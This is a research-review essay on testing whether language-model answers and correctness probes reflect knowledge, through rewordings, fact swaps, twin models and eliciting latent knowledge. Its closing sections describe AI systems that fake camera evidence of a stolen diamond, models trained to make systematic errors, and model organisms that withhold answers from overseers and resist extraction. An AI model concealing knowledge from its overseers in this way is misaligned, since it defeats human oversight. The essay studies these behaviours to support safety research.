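Here p₀ is the share of answers to the original question that are right, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions. The second factor is a geometric mean, so a single low share reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If a model always answers seven related questions correctly and gets the eighth right only 10% of the time, the geometric mean is 0.75 and the ordinary average is 0.89. If it never gets the eighth right, the score is 0.

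The researchers then looked only at facts that four models, with 30 to 32 billion parameters, had answered correctly in every sample. They compared the highest-scoring 35% of these facts with the lowest-scoring 35%. When the models were pressured with answers supposedly given by other systems, their accuracy was 81% to 88% on the high-scoring facts and 71% to 77% on the low-scoring ones. The gap was about 10 to 12 points for every model.

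Answers to related questions therefore help predict whether the original answer will hold up under pressure. However, the high-scoring facts were also more popular and easier. Another language model rated each fact's popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for the high-scoring group and 4 for the low-scoring group. Popularity alone could explain why a model does better on the related questions for these facts and also resists pressure better.

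Accuracy also depended on how the model answered. On the low-scoring facts, Qwen2.5 was 74.0% accurate under pressure when it answered directly, 68.1% when it reasoned in writing first, and 76.7% when the researchers asked it to reconsider its first answer. A safety score therefore applies to the combination of an answer and the way the model reached it.

### Is one right answer enough?

The 13 right answers about Moreau could count as evidence that the model knows his birthplace or that it doesn't. Faghih and colleagues report both interpretations. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks, filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, and had 13 models answer the rest with no randomness in word choice. In a check of about 1,250 rewordings, human judges agreed with the filter at least 92% of the time on every benchmark.

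The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly under each of three standards. SimpleQA contains difficult questions with short factual answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that many people answer wrongly.

| Benchmark | Original wording | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 85.7 | 58.5 |

On SimpleQA, about a third of the answers that were right in the original wording were not right in every wording.

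Faghih and colleagues argue that one right answer is strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, because a guess is so unlikely to succeed. Even if a model knew only that the capital of France is a city, it would have thousands of names to choose from. This is a good argument about blind guesses. If a guess succeeds with probability g, and guesses in n wordings are independent, the chance of at least one success is

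1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

If a model guesses independently in each of nine wordings, with one chance in 5,000 of being right each time, it has only a 0.2% chance of being right at least once. If a cue such as a name raises the chance per guess to 10%, that figure rises to 61%. Adding wordings makes the one-success standard easier to meet and the every-wording standard harder. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right in each wording would pass the every-wording standard 63% of the time with nine wordings, but only 21% of the time with thirty. Requiring a right answer in most wordings avoids this problem, since adding wordings only makes the estimated share of right answers more precise.

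Another of their experiments helps to test the one-success standard. They asked models to reword each SimpleQA question before answering it. If models often fail only because of how a question is worded, this should produce more right answers without many more wrong ones. That happened with GPT-4.1, whose right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% of questions, while its wrong answers rose only from 50.0% to 50.2%. For GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Only about a tenth of its additional answers were right, a lower rate than before, so it seems mainly to have guessed more often.

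### Giving wrong answers the same chance

One argument for the one-success standard is that a model can fail a question because of its wording rather than a lack of knowledge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows this for multiple-choice questions, where researchers often count the option to which a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. They trained one small model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back, so the training data contained the same information in different words. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short passage, the model trained on the original text scored 44.5% and the other scored 40.1%.

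Their method, ParaEval, adds up to five rewordings of every option and gives each option the score of its best wording:

score of option i = the highest log P(wording of option i | question)

With this method, the first model scored 41.5% and the second 42.7%. The first model's lead had apparently come from familiarity with the benchmark's phrasing.

Janeiro and colleagues use the best wording of the right option because they want to know whether a model knows a fact in any form. They do the same for the wrong options, which matters because any answer, true or false, does better when more wordings of it are tried. Rewording only the right option raised their smallest English model's accuracy on easy science questions by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12.

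The one-success standard of Faghih and colleagues counts a right answer if any wording produces it, but doesn't apply the same rule to wrong answers. If it did, the model in the invented example would count as knowing both that Moreau was born in Argentina and that he was born in France. A fairer test would choose a plausible wrong answer in advance and count how often at least one wording produces it. If such wrong answers appear as often as right ones, a single success is weak evidence of knowledge.

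One success can show that a model has stored a fact, provided that no cue supplies the answer and comparable wrong answers succeed much less often. Success in most cases is the better standard for safety, since someone relying on a model needs it to be right however they word the question. But the guess about Sjöberg passes both standards.

### The stability of the probe's verdict

A probe's classification is stable if its score stays on the same side of a cutoff. This stability is also different from an answer's safety, which depends on whether the model's answers remain true across the neighborhood.

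Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared answers with probe verdicts in 21 models, using their P-StaT framework. They first asked each model whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The median model stopped accepting about half of the true city statements it had accepted before. When the added statements were about places from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the figure was 27%.

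To test the probe, they trained it to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with the invented statements labeled true. Retraining changed the probe's classification from true to not true for fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities, and for fewer than 8% in each of the three subjects.

The two tests changed different things, so they don't establish that the models' internal beliefs are steady even when their answers are not. The added statements changed what the model had read before it answered, whereas the new labels changed only the probe and left the hidden states of the true statements as they were. The small effect of the new labels may only mean that a few thousand clear examples of true and false statements are enough to keep a probe stable.

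Dies and colleagues also used a probe for whether given statements are true, which should classify a true statement the same way whatever the model answers. A correctness probe's score should fall when the answer changes from right to wrong. If the score stayed high while the model alternated between "Argentina" and "France", it would be stable but often wrong.

### Beliefs that survive alongside other beliefs

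Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure stability by combining statements. For a statement P that a probe classifies as true, they take every other statement x that the probe does not classify as false. They then apply a probe to the sentence "Given x, P" to estimate the probability of P given x. The stability of P is

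γ(P) = (number of statements x for which the probability of P given x is above t) / (number of all such statements x)

The cutoff t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as true. If P's probability stays above t with 176 of 200 other statements, P's stability is 0.88. The typical average across 12 models was also 0.88 for statements about cities, compared with 0.71 for medical statements and 0.74 for word definitions.

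These figures come entirely from probe verdicts, so the researchers also checked whether they predict what models do. They paired statements that the probe rated about equally likely to be true but that differed in stability. They asked the model about each one, challenged its answer three times as a disagreeing user might, and measured how much the probability of its first answer moved. The less stable statements moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 and entirely below it in one. The probe's verdicts are thus plausibly but only weakly linked to how firmly models hold their answers.

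Statements that were unusually stable in one model also tended to be unusually stable in others, even after accounting for each statement's probability. The correlation was positive for 99% of model pairs, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31 across the three subjects. A belief's stability may therefore depend partly on the statement, just as some questions are easy for nearly every model. The shared pattern could also come from the method, since the researchers used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

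### Comparing safe and unsafe answers of equal difficulty

None of these studies tests a correctness probe on right answers that differ in safety. Such a test could distinguish the three views of what these probes detect. It would work as follows:

1. Train an ordinary correctness probe on one set of questions, using only the original wordings and labels for right and wrong answers.
2. Take new questions that the model answers correctly and measure each answer's safety across rewordings, distracting passages and questions about similar subjects.
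3. Label an answer safe if it scores at least 0.9 in every neighborhood, and unsafe if it scores 0.5 or less in any of them. Leave out the rest.
4. Pair each safe answer with an unsafe one to an equally difficult question.
5. Run the probe once on the original wording of each question, and count the pairs in which the safe answer scores higher.

A probe with no information about safety would score the safe answer higher in about half of the pairs. With 400 pairs, that share would usually fall between 45% and 55% by chance. The probe is never run on the changed prompts, so the stability of its scores cannot affect the result.

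The test needs the fourth step because safe answers tend to be answers to easier questions. Suppose 160 of 200 safe answers are to easy questions, compared with 60 of 200 unsafe ones. A probe that detected only difficulty would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5 within pairs of equal difficulty.

Difficulty could be measured by how many other models answer the question correctly, but the pairs should also share a format, a relation such as "born in", and similar popularity. In *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each multiple-choice question applies to two subjects of the same type, such as two universities, one with many entries in a public database and one with few. Llama 3 8B answered 75.6% of the questions correctly for the well-documented subjects and 61.0% for the others, so using the same question isn't enough to make two cases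 equally difficult. When Zong and colleagues also required low uncertainty about the answer, the figures fell to 65.1% and 43.7%. A matched test could apply each question to two equally well-documented subjects.

The three views make different predictions only if the test separates two kinds of unsafe answer. Some are guesses with little connection to the subject. Others come from a strong association. For example, a model might answer "Chicago" to every question about Obama and a city, and so be right about where he taught law. Blocking the model's attention to the subject, as Cheang and colleagues did for false answers, would help distinguish the two kinds.

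| Right answer | If the probe detects knowledge | If it detects difficulty | If it detects strength of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | High score | Same as its pair | High score |
| Unsafe, weak association | Low score | Same as its pair | Low score |
| Unsafe, strong association | Low score | Same as its pair | High score |

If researchers pooled all the unsafe answers, they could mistake a probe that detects strength of recall for one that detects knowledge, because both would give many of those answers low scores.

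If the result is near 50%, the hidden states might still contain information about safety that the probe doesn't use, because correctness labels train it to give successful guesses high scores. To find out, researchers could train a second probe directly on the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and test it on new pairs. If the second probe succeeded, the first probe's failure would be due to the correctness labels rather than a lack of safety information in the hidden states.

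Matching can also remove differences that come from knowledge. Knowing an answer usually makes a model more likely to give it, so the main comparison should not match on answer probability. A second comparison that does could show whether the probe adds any information beyond that probability.

### Making the same answer more or less safe

Even careful matching may miss some difference between two questions, so another approach uses the same question twice and changes how easily the model's right answer could have been wrong. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts that it had got wrong. After training on many rewordings of each question and answer, the model was right 92.4% of the time, but only 30.9% on average under misleading contexts. They then trained a copy of this model further to give the same answers when related or unrelated text came before the question. The copy was right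 93.0% of the time, and 60.6% under misleading contexts.

Both versions therefore get nearly the same questions right, but one is twice as robust. Researchers could train a correctness probe on ordinary questions answered by both versions, then compare its scores for each on the new facts. A probe that detected only question difficulty should score the two versions about equally, while one that detected knowledge should score the more robust version higher.

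However, the extra training may have taught the model to ignore whatever comes before a question. It would then resist misleading passages without knowing the facts any better, and it might ignore correct information too. The comparison should also measure safety with rewordings and related questions, because the model can't pass those tests by ignoring context.

### When a stable answer is only a habit

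A model can give a stable answer out of habit rather than knowledge. It answers "Sweden" for Sjöberg in 28 of 30 rewordings, although it knows almost nothing about her. Saynova and colleagues found thousands of consistent answers about invented subjects, so the worry is realistic. False answers can be just as stable. In their work on graded stability, Dies and colleagues point out that an incorrect judgment that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable but unreliable.

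Part of the solution is to include cases where the habit gives the wrong answer. Answering "Sweden" is wrong for Americans with Swedish names, and it was right for only 19 of the 30 people with names like Sjöberg's. A researcher can also ask about names that belong to nobody. If the model answers "Sweden" just as consistently for them, its consistency about Sjöberg is no evidence that it has stored anything about her.

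Such answers would make a useful third group in the matched test. A probe that detects knowledge should score them lower than recalled answers to equally difficult questions, even when both kinds of answer are just as consistent when the questions are reworded. If it scores both kinds the same, it may be detecting how dependable an answer is rather than whether the model has the fact.

The objection is weaker for arithmetic. A habit that gives the right product for 17 × 23 and for every similar problem is a way of multiplying, and it would be odd to call its results lucky. Guessing someone's birthplace from a name that suggests it can be just as unlikely to produce a wrong answer, but the guess still doesn't depend on where the person was born. To detect this, a researcher has to change the fact as well as the question.

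## Testing whether the answer would change if the fact did

Sensitivity, the condition that a model would not have given its answer if that answer had been false, is harder to test than safety. A researcher can create nearby cases by rewording a question, but rewording doesn't change where Astrid Lindgren was born. A finished model's weights are fixed, so the question of what it would have answered if she had been born in Minnesota is about a model trained on different biographies.

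The hidden state h depends on the text x that the model is processing, including anything it has already written, and on its weights W:

h = f(x, W)

A different fact can therefore change the hidden state, and with it the answer, only by changing x or W. Researchers can change either one as a substitute for changing the fact, but changing x tests something different from changing W.

### Changing the fact in the prompt

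The easiest substitute for changing a fact is to state a different one in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) does this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". If the model continues with "Google", its answer has followed the text. But this tells us little about why the model says "Apple" when it answers from memory, because here it is reading or copying a fact instead of recalling one.

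Even a model that keeps the true answer may be copying it from the subject's name instead of recalling it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that the subject's name contains the true answer in 62.3% of the sentences in one dataset of this kind.

A false statement in the prompt also leaves the stored fact in place. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accept 24 false claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. When the claims were in its instructions, the model acted on most of them, for example when it wrote code for a smart oven, but it often abandoned them when another model argued against them.

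Changing the prompt is still the right test when the prompt is the model's only source for the fact, as when it includes a record of a patient's blood group.

### Facts that changed over time

Some facts have changed on their own, and models trained at different times have read different texts about them. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built small chat models for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. They gave each model a list of three successive US presidents and the years they took office, and asked it to name the next one.

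For the president who took office in 2017, no model up to 2016 named Donald Trump, and every later model did. The model from 2000 correctly named Bill Clinton for 1993, but it also named him for 2001, 2009, 2017 and 2021, so he was probably just its default answer. Earlier models correctly named Barack Obama for 2009, but those from 2015 on named George W. Bush, so later models can get a fact wrong even when the training text still contains it.

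These comparisons have two weaknesses. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), each year's base model continues the training of the previous year's, so two neighboring models differ by a whole year of text. The older model's training text also contains nothing about the later election, rather than reporting that someone else won. The comparison therefore shows that a model acquires an answer once its training text contains it, but not that the model would have given a different answer if the text had been different. Questions about who currently holds an office come closer to showing this, because texts from 2005 and 2013 name different presidents.

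Models can also follow changes that few texts state outright. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers the year a model treats as the present from the verb tense it prefers after "In [year] there". Across 13 models, the inferred year differed from the end of the model's training data by 0.85 years on average.

### Twin models and edited weights

Training two small models that differ in one fact comes closest to showing how a model would have answered if that fact had been different. Both models start from the same weights and train on the same texts in the same order, except for that fact. For example, one would be trained on texts in which Karin Sjöberg, the invented painter whose country of birth a model guessed from her name, was born in Sweden, and the other on texts in which she was born in the United States. If both answer "Sweden", the answer does not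 depend on the fact.

The twins' training texts should mention her birthplace equally often, and no more often than the original model's did. Suppose the original texts mentioned it once and the model never stored it. Changing that mention would not change the guess, which is the correct result. If the researcher instead added thousands of new documents saying she was born in the United States, the second twin would learn to answer "United States", and the original guess would wrongly appear to depend on the fact.

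Every mention of the fact also has to change. For each of 20 answers, *DATE-LM* (2025) swapped in a different answer in half of the training examples. After training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the swapped answer in 44% of cases and the original in 37%. It is harder to decide which related facts to change. If Sjöberg had been born in Minnesota, she might never have exhibited in Stockholm, so the researcher has to choose whether the second set of texts still mentions those exhibitions.

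Training a pair of models for every fact takes a lot of compute. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an approximation that takes less. They trained a network that reads a passage and produces extra weights for a 4-billion-parameter model, which then answers questions without seeing the passage. To test it, they wrote pairs of passages that differed only in one invented value, such as a name or date, and asked the same question about both.

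The model answered correctly for both passages in 56.3% of pairs, compared with 88.6% when the passage was in its prompt. It gave the other passage's value in only 0.5% of answers, so most failures came from facts it had not stored or could not retrieve. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, for example by moving a famous landmark, the model followed the passage 56.1% of the time and its earlier knowledge 32.4% of the time. However, Zhong and colleagues trained the network to imitate a model that has the passage in its prompt, so facts stored this way may behave more like text the model is reading than like facts it learned in ordinary training.

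Researchers can also edit a finished model. Slocum and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. Directly changing the weights associated with a fact often changed one consequence of a claim but left others as they were. Training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, worked much better. The model then usually defended the new claims when challenged, unless they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

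Both methods have the same problem as adding thousands of documents about Sjöberg. They write a new answer into the model, so an answer guessed from a name would change just as a stored fact would. An edit therefore tests whether a researcher can replace an answer, but reveals little about what the original answer depended on.

### Two hidden worlds behind one prompt

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, August 2026) avoids the problem of the past by using facts the models have never seen. The study gave two models small tables of candidates and asked whether exactly one met the requirements. One value that could affect the answer was missing. The study told the models that missing meant unknown, not false, and allowed them one call to a tool that would supply the value.

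In one example, a candidate needed "yes" in three fields. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and her third value was missing. If that value is "no", the correct answer is "Lucas", but if it is "yes", both qualify and the correct answer is that no single candidate can be established. Each prompt therefore has two possible hidden values, and the model sees the same text either way. The first model, Qwen3-32B, noted in its reasoning that Emma might qualify, but left her out because it could not confirm this, and answered "Lucas" without using the tool.

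Bronder's program detects such answers without access to the hidden value. It tries every permitted value for the missing field and works out the correct answer for each. If the correct answers differ and the model has named a candidate without checking, its answer is unsupported.

In the first experiment, Qwen answered 64 prompts that were each missing a value. It used the tool successfully in 41 cases and correctly declined to name anyone in two. The other 21 answers were unsupported; 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. The program then fetched the missing value for these 21 prompts and let the model answer again.

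| | Before fetching | After fetching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Supported answers | 43 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

After fetching the evidence, the model corrected all 10 errors and kept all 11 answers it had gotten right by luck. Judged by correctness alone, fetching the evidence seems to have helped in only 10 cases, but it also gave the model a reason for the other 11 answers. In 32 more cases, where the table was already complete, every answer stayed correct.

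A larger experiment tested whether the improvement came from the extra turn, since a model may reconsider whenever someone replies. Of 512 first responses from Qwen, 33 were unsupported. Bronder restarted each of these conversations from the same point with three tool replies that differed only in one code letter. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the reply counted against it and kept it in all 33 when the reply supported it. When the reply contained no value, the answer did not change. The letters had different meanings in different prompts, so the model could not succeed just by withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter.

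By design, these answers would have been the same before the check whatever the missing value was, but after the check they followed the value. The other model, Gemma 4 31B, used the tool in all 512 first responses and made no unsupported claims, so Bronder had nothing to repair. The two models had different prompt formats, and Gemma ran with settings chosen for Qwen, so the contrast may not be due to the models themselves. Both kinds of task were artificial, and the study tested only whether evidence makes a model withdraw a claim, not whether it makes an overly cautious model commit to one.

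### What no probe can detect

Bronder did not use probes, but the design shows a limit that applies to every probe. The model has the same weights and reads the same text in both hidden worlds. If it has also written the same words so far, x and W are identical, and so is h. Because a probe computes its score from h, it must give the lucky answer and the error the same score, at every layer and however complex the probe is.

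If each unsupported answer occurs once in each world, the correct and incorrect answers have the same set of scores. The AUROC on these cases is therefore exactly 0.5, and more training data cannot raise it. If one world is more common, the probe can learn how common it is, but not which world a particular answer belongs to.

A probe can at most detect that support is missing. Suppose one did this perfectly, scoring each of the 43 supported answers 1 and each of the 21 unsupported ones 0. When tested against correctness, the supported answers would score above all 10 errors, and the 11 lucky answers would tie with the errors, so the AUROC would be (43 + ½ × 11) / 54, or 0.90. No probe could be expected to predict correctness better, because nothing in the hidden states indicates the missing value. These tasks don't require a probe, since the missing field and the unused tool are visible in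 the text. A probe could be more useful for facts recalled from memory, where the text doesn't show whether the model has stored the answer.

The same limit applies to memory when the weights would have been the same had the fact been different. If no training text mentioned Sjöberg's birthplace, a model's weights would be the same whether she was born in Sweden or the United States, unless her birthplace affected some other text. A probe might detect that the model is guessing, but not whether the guess is right. Likewise, a model whose training ended in June will name the same prime minister before and after a July election if nothing in the prompt reflects the result. Its hidden states will also be the same, so a probe that reads them can't detect whether the answer is still correct.

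### Truth-tracking profiles

A model that can look things up can respond to new facts in ways that its weights alone can't. Reynolds (August 2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, therefore proposes assessing the whole arrangement that produces an answer, including the model, its prompt and any tools, records or human reviewers. The paper profiles each arrangement by the routes through which facts can affect its answers and by how those routes check one another.

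Nozick set conditions for one person to know one thing. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely, to mean a pattern of support that makes an arrangement's answers likely to be right across a range of tasks. This support can be inherited or live. A model inherits support when people have corrected their texts against the facts and training has preserved the effects of those corrections. Support is live only if a new discrepancy can still affect the answer, so a model on its own has no live support once its training is fixed.

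An arrangement can correct its own errors only if it has five features:

- changes in the relevant fact reach it;
- it can register a mismatch;
- the check does not just repeat the original error;
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response;
- the arrangement can improve the answer in time.

A thermometer whose independent monitor raises correct alerts has the first four features, but it lacks the fifth if everyone ignores the alerts. In Bronder's experiments, the tool gave access to the missing value, the program detected the lack of support, and Qwen's withdrawals completed the correction.

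Reynolds proposes three experiments and has run none of them on real models. The first gives a medical system access to records, a measuring tool, or both. Records should mainly help with questions that guidelines can answer, and the measuring tool with questions about a patient's current state. If records alone helped equally with both kinds of question, that would count against the distinction between routes. The second compares two equally accurate checkers with the same information, one related to the model that wrote the answer and one trained separately. The checker that repeats fewer of that model's errors should be more useful.

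The third experiment tests sensitivity directly by comparing a system that has a frozen copy of a record with one that has live access to it. The record changes in one condition and stays the same in the other. Both systems can give the same correct answer if the record stays the same, but only the one with live access can follow a change. Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory, which considers only what up-to-date information reaches the system, predicts the same result. This weakens the experiment as a test of the theory, but it can still test whether an answer depends on a fact.

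### A fact-swap test for a probe

A researcher can test a probe in a similar way by swapping a fact and checking whether the answer and the probe's score follow. The simplest version uses two passages. Passage A gives Sweden as the birthplace of an invented person, and passage B gives Argentina. The researcher supplies each answer after each passage and reads the probe's score at the end of the answer. Here are invented scores:

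| | "Sweden" | "Argentina" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage A (born in Sweden) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Passage B (born in Argentina) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The probe's response to the fact is the average score of the two matching answers minus that of the two mismatched ones: (0.90 + 0.70)/2 − (0.30 + 0.60)/2 = 0.35. Any general preference for "Sweden" and any general effect of either passage cancel out, because "Sweden" and each passage appear once in each average.

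Adding irrelevant text can change a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes for the truth of given statements by putting other sentences before them. One logistic probe on Llama 2 7B, trained without such sentences, gave science answers an average score of 0.50 when they stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting sentences and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. But sentences made of random characters moved the score about as much as relevant ones did, and unrelated sentences moved it 0.9 times as much. A fact-swap test should therefore also measure how much unrelated passages of the same length move the score.

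Using invented people also avoids conflicts with what the model already knows. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that passages that conflict with a model's stored knowledge change its internal representation of truth more than passages that agree with it. With a famous person, a change in the score might reflect this conflict instead of the new fact.

The probe may still be checking only whether the answer matches the passage. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, makes the general point that one can tell what a probe measures only from cases where the possible labels disagree. Two changes to the passages create such cases:

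- Both passages can mention both countries, for example as the place of birth and the place of work. Matching a single word is then not enough.
- The passage can present the false birthplace as part of a novel, while the question asks where the real Astrid Lindgren was born. The text has changed but the fact has not, so "Sweden" should keep its high score.

A probe that passes both checks may still only detect what a passage implies, and the strictest control is to remove the passage and use twin models:

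1. Train a correctness probe on the original model with ordinary questions, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Continue training two copies of the model on texts about several hundred invented people. The texts differ only in each person's birthplace, and some people appear in many texts and others in only one.
3. Ask both twins the same questions without any passage, and run the probe on each.
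4. Train a third copy on the first twin's texts in a different order. If an answer changes between these two copies, a change between the twins is weak evidence that it depends on the fact.

Both twins learn their facts from invented texts, so any trace left by implanting a fact should be about the same in both. Probes can sometimes detect such traces. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes mostly scored implanted falsehoods as true and the real facts as false, but that probes trained to find the falsehoods could still identify all but the most plausible.

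If one twin answers "Sweden" and the other "United States", each in line with its own texts, the answer has changed with the fact. A probe that detects knowledge should give both answers high scores. If both twins answer "Sweden", only one is right, but they probably reached the answer in nearly the same way, so the probe should give both low scores. If it gives both high scores, it may be detecting a strong association or an easy guess. Comparing answers to equally difficult questions would help separate these explanations.

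A third outcome is that the second twin answers "Norway". Strictly, the first twin's answer then counts as sensitive, because the second twin did not say "Sweden" when that was false. But that twin hasn't learned the new fact, so it is better to count such cases separately.

### Where safety and sensitivity disagree

A fact swap and a test of nearby cases can give opposite verdicts on the same answer:

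| Correct answer | Nearby cases | Fact swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Sweden", guessed from a name that almost only Swedes have | Safe | Insensitive |
| "Argentina", stored but retrieved in only 13 of 30 wordings | Unsafe | Sensitive |
| "Lucas", given without the missing value | Unsafe | Insensitive |
| 391 for 17 × 23, from a method that works on similar problems | Safe | No verdict |

The verdict on "Lucas" assumes that the nearby cases include one where the missing field has its other possible value. Rewording the table would not reveal the problem, because every version would omit the same value. The last column gives no verdict for arithmetic because arithmetic facts cannot be swapped.

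The first two rows are the most useful for testing a probe. A probe meant to help avoid errors should score the guess from the name higher, since it is almost always right, but a probe meant to detect whether the model has stored the fact should score "Argentina" higher, even though the model often fails to retrieve it. Correctness labels collected over many wordings favor the first ranking.

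## What lucky answers mean for eliciting latent knowledge

A researcher who swaps facts or counts errors in nearby cases has to know the right answers. But people most need a model's knowledge when they can't check its answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to report what it knows in such cases.

### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates equipment to protect a diamond. The system's predictor uses the camera's view and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for plans that lead to good-looking videos. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the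 camera still shows it in place.

The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond. The plan is part of its input, so its internal state can differ between a plan that protects the diamond and one that fakes the video. The limit that identical hidden states place on probes therefore doesn't apply here.

An obvious solution is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple scenes where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator works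 out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. If people judge every training scene correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training, so they get the same score. They differ only when a plan fools people, in which case only the direct translator reports the theft.

On the training scenes, the human simulator's right answers are lucky because they are insensitive. The simulator reports that the diamond is there because the scene would convince a person, and it would report the same if a thief had replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. The answers still look safe if the nearby cases include only simple scenes, where people would notice any tampering.

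Harder training examples help only up to a point. To make one, a person could tamper with the camera in a way that fools other people, then label the scene correctly. But a reporter could pass training on such examples by simulating a more careful observer who looks for every trick a person could devise, and it would still miss tricks that no person understands.

Researchers could also look for suspicious patterns in the answers. Suppose, for plans with some harmless-looking feature, the predictor predicts tampering in 49% of cases and real protection in 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half. A person who doesn't understand the feature thinks tampering and real protection are equally unlikely, and sees them as rival explanations of the same video. A human simulator would therefore report each about 25% of the time, but almost never both together. A direct translator would report 49%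 and 1%, without this pattern. Researchers could penalize the pattern in training, but Christiano and colleagues show how a human simulator could learn to adjust its answers to avoid it.

### A correctness probe as the reporter

A correctness probe is a natural candidate for a reporter because it reads hidden states, takes little compute to train, and doesn't rely on the model answering truthfully. An overseer could ask the model whether the diamond is safe and use the probe to decide whether to believe the answer.

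However, the labels exist only where people know the answer, so the probe has to be trained on questions people can check and then used on questions they can't. Even a few predictable labeling mistakes can be a problem because, as Christiano and colleagues note, a human simulator would reproduce them and so score better in training than a direct translator. They suggest penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, and having another AI system point out how a label might be mistaken.

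A correctness probe predicts whether an answer is true, whereas an honest report of the model's beliefs would include its false ones. Suppose a diamond has been stolen and the probe gives a low score to the model's answer, "the diamond is safe". The model may believe the answer, or it may represent the theft and conceal it. The label "incorrect" applies in both cases, but the first calls for better information, while the second is a reason not to trust the model.

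Lucky answers also train the probe to rely on cues that may fail on new questions. Suppose that, on questions people can check, a model is right 90% of the time when it guesses from names that hint at the answer and 95% of the time when it recalls the answer. An ideal probe scores the guesses 0.90 and the recalled answers 0.95. The overseer then uses the probe on questions about emigrant families, where the same names are a poor clue. Guesses are now right only 30% of the time, while recalled answers are still right 95% of the time. But the hidden states look the same as before, so the probe still scores the guesses 0.90. The overseer therefore expects 90% of the guesses to be right and can't discover the error by checking the answers.

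### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced models on which this kind of generalization can be tested. The researchers trained them to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In one addition task, the model had to say whether a sum was correct. With "Bob" in the prompt, it accepted a result only if the first digit was one too high. Training eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets produced 96 quirky models.

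They then trained linear probes on Alice prompts to predict the correct answers, and tested them on Bob prompts. On Alice prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to predict either one. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's errors, while one that had learned to detect the correct answer would not.

The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovered:

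share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor and ceiling are both AUROCs measured against the truth. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In this harder test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

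Some of Bob's answers are right by luck. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, his answers depend only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". We can't tell from the cases he gets right whether a probe is following the truth or Bob's rule, so the researchers compared the two using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree.

Probes on later layers were less predictable, but those on middle layers usually kept following the truth, which is good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer it doesn't give. But the models had learned the right answers for Alice prompts in the same training that taught them Bob's errors, and nothing encouraged them to hide those answers. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their models withhold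 an answer when the overseer appears not to know it and resist attempts to extract it, though they can still answer correctly.

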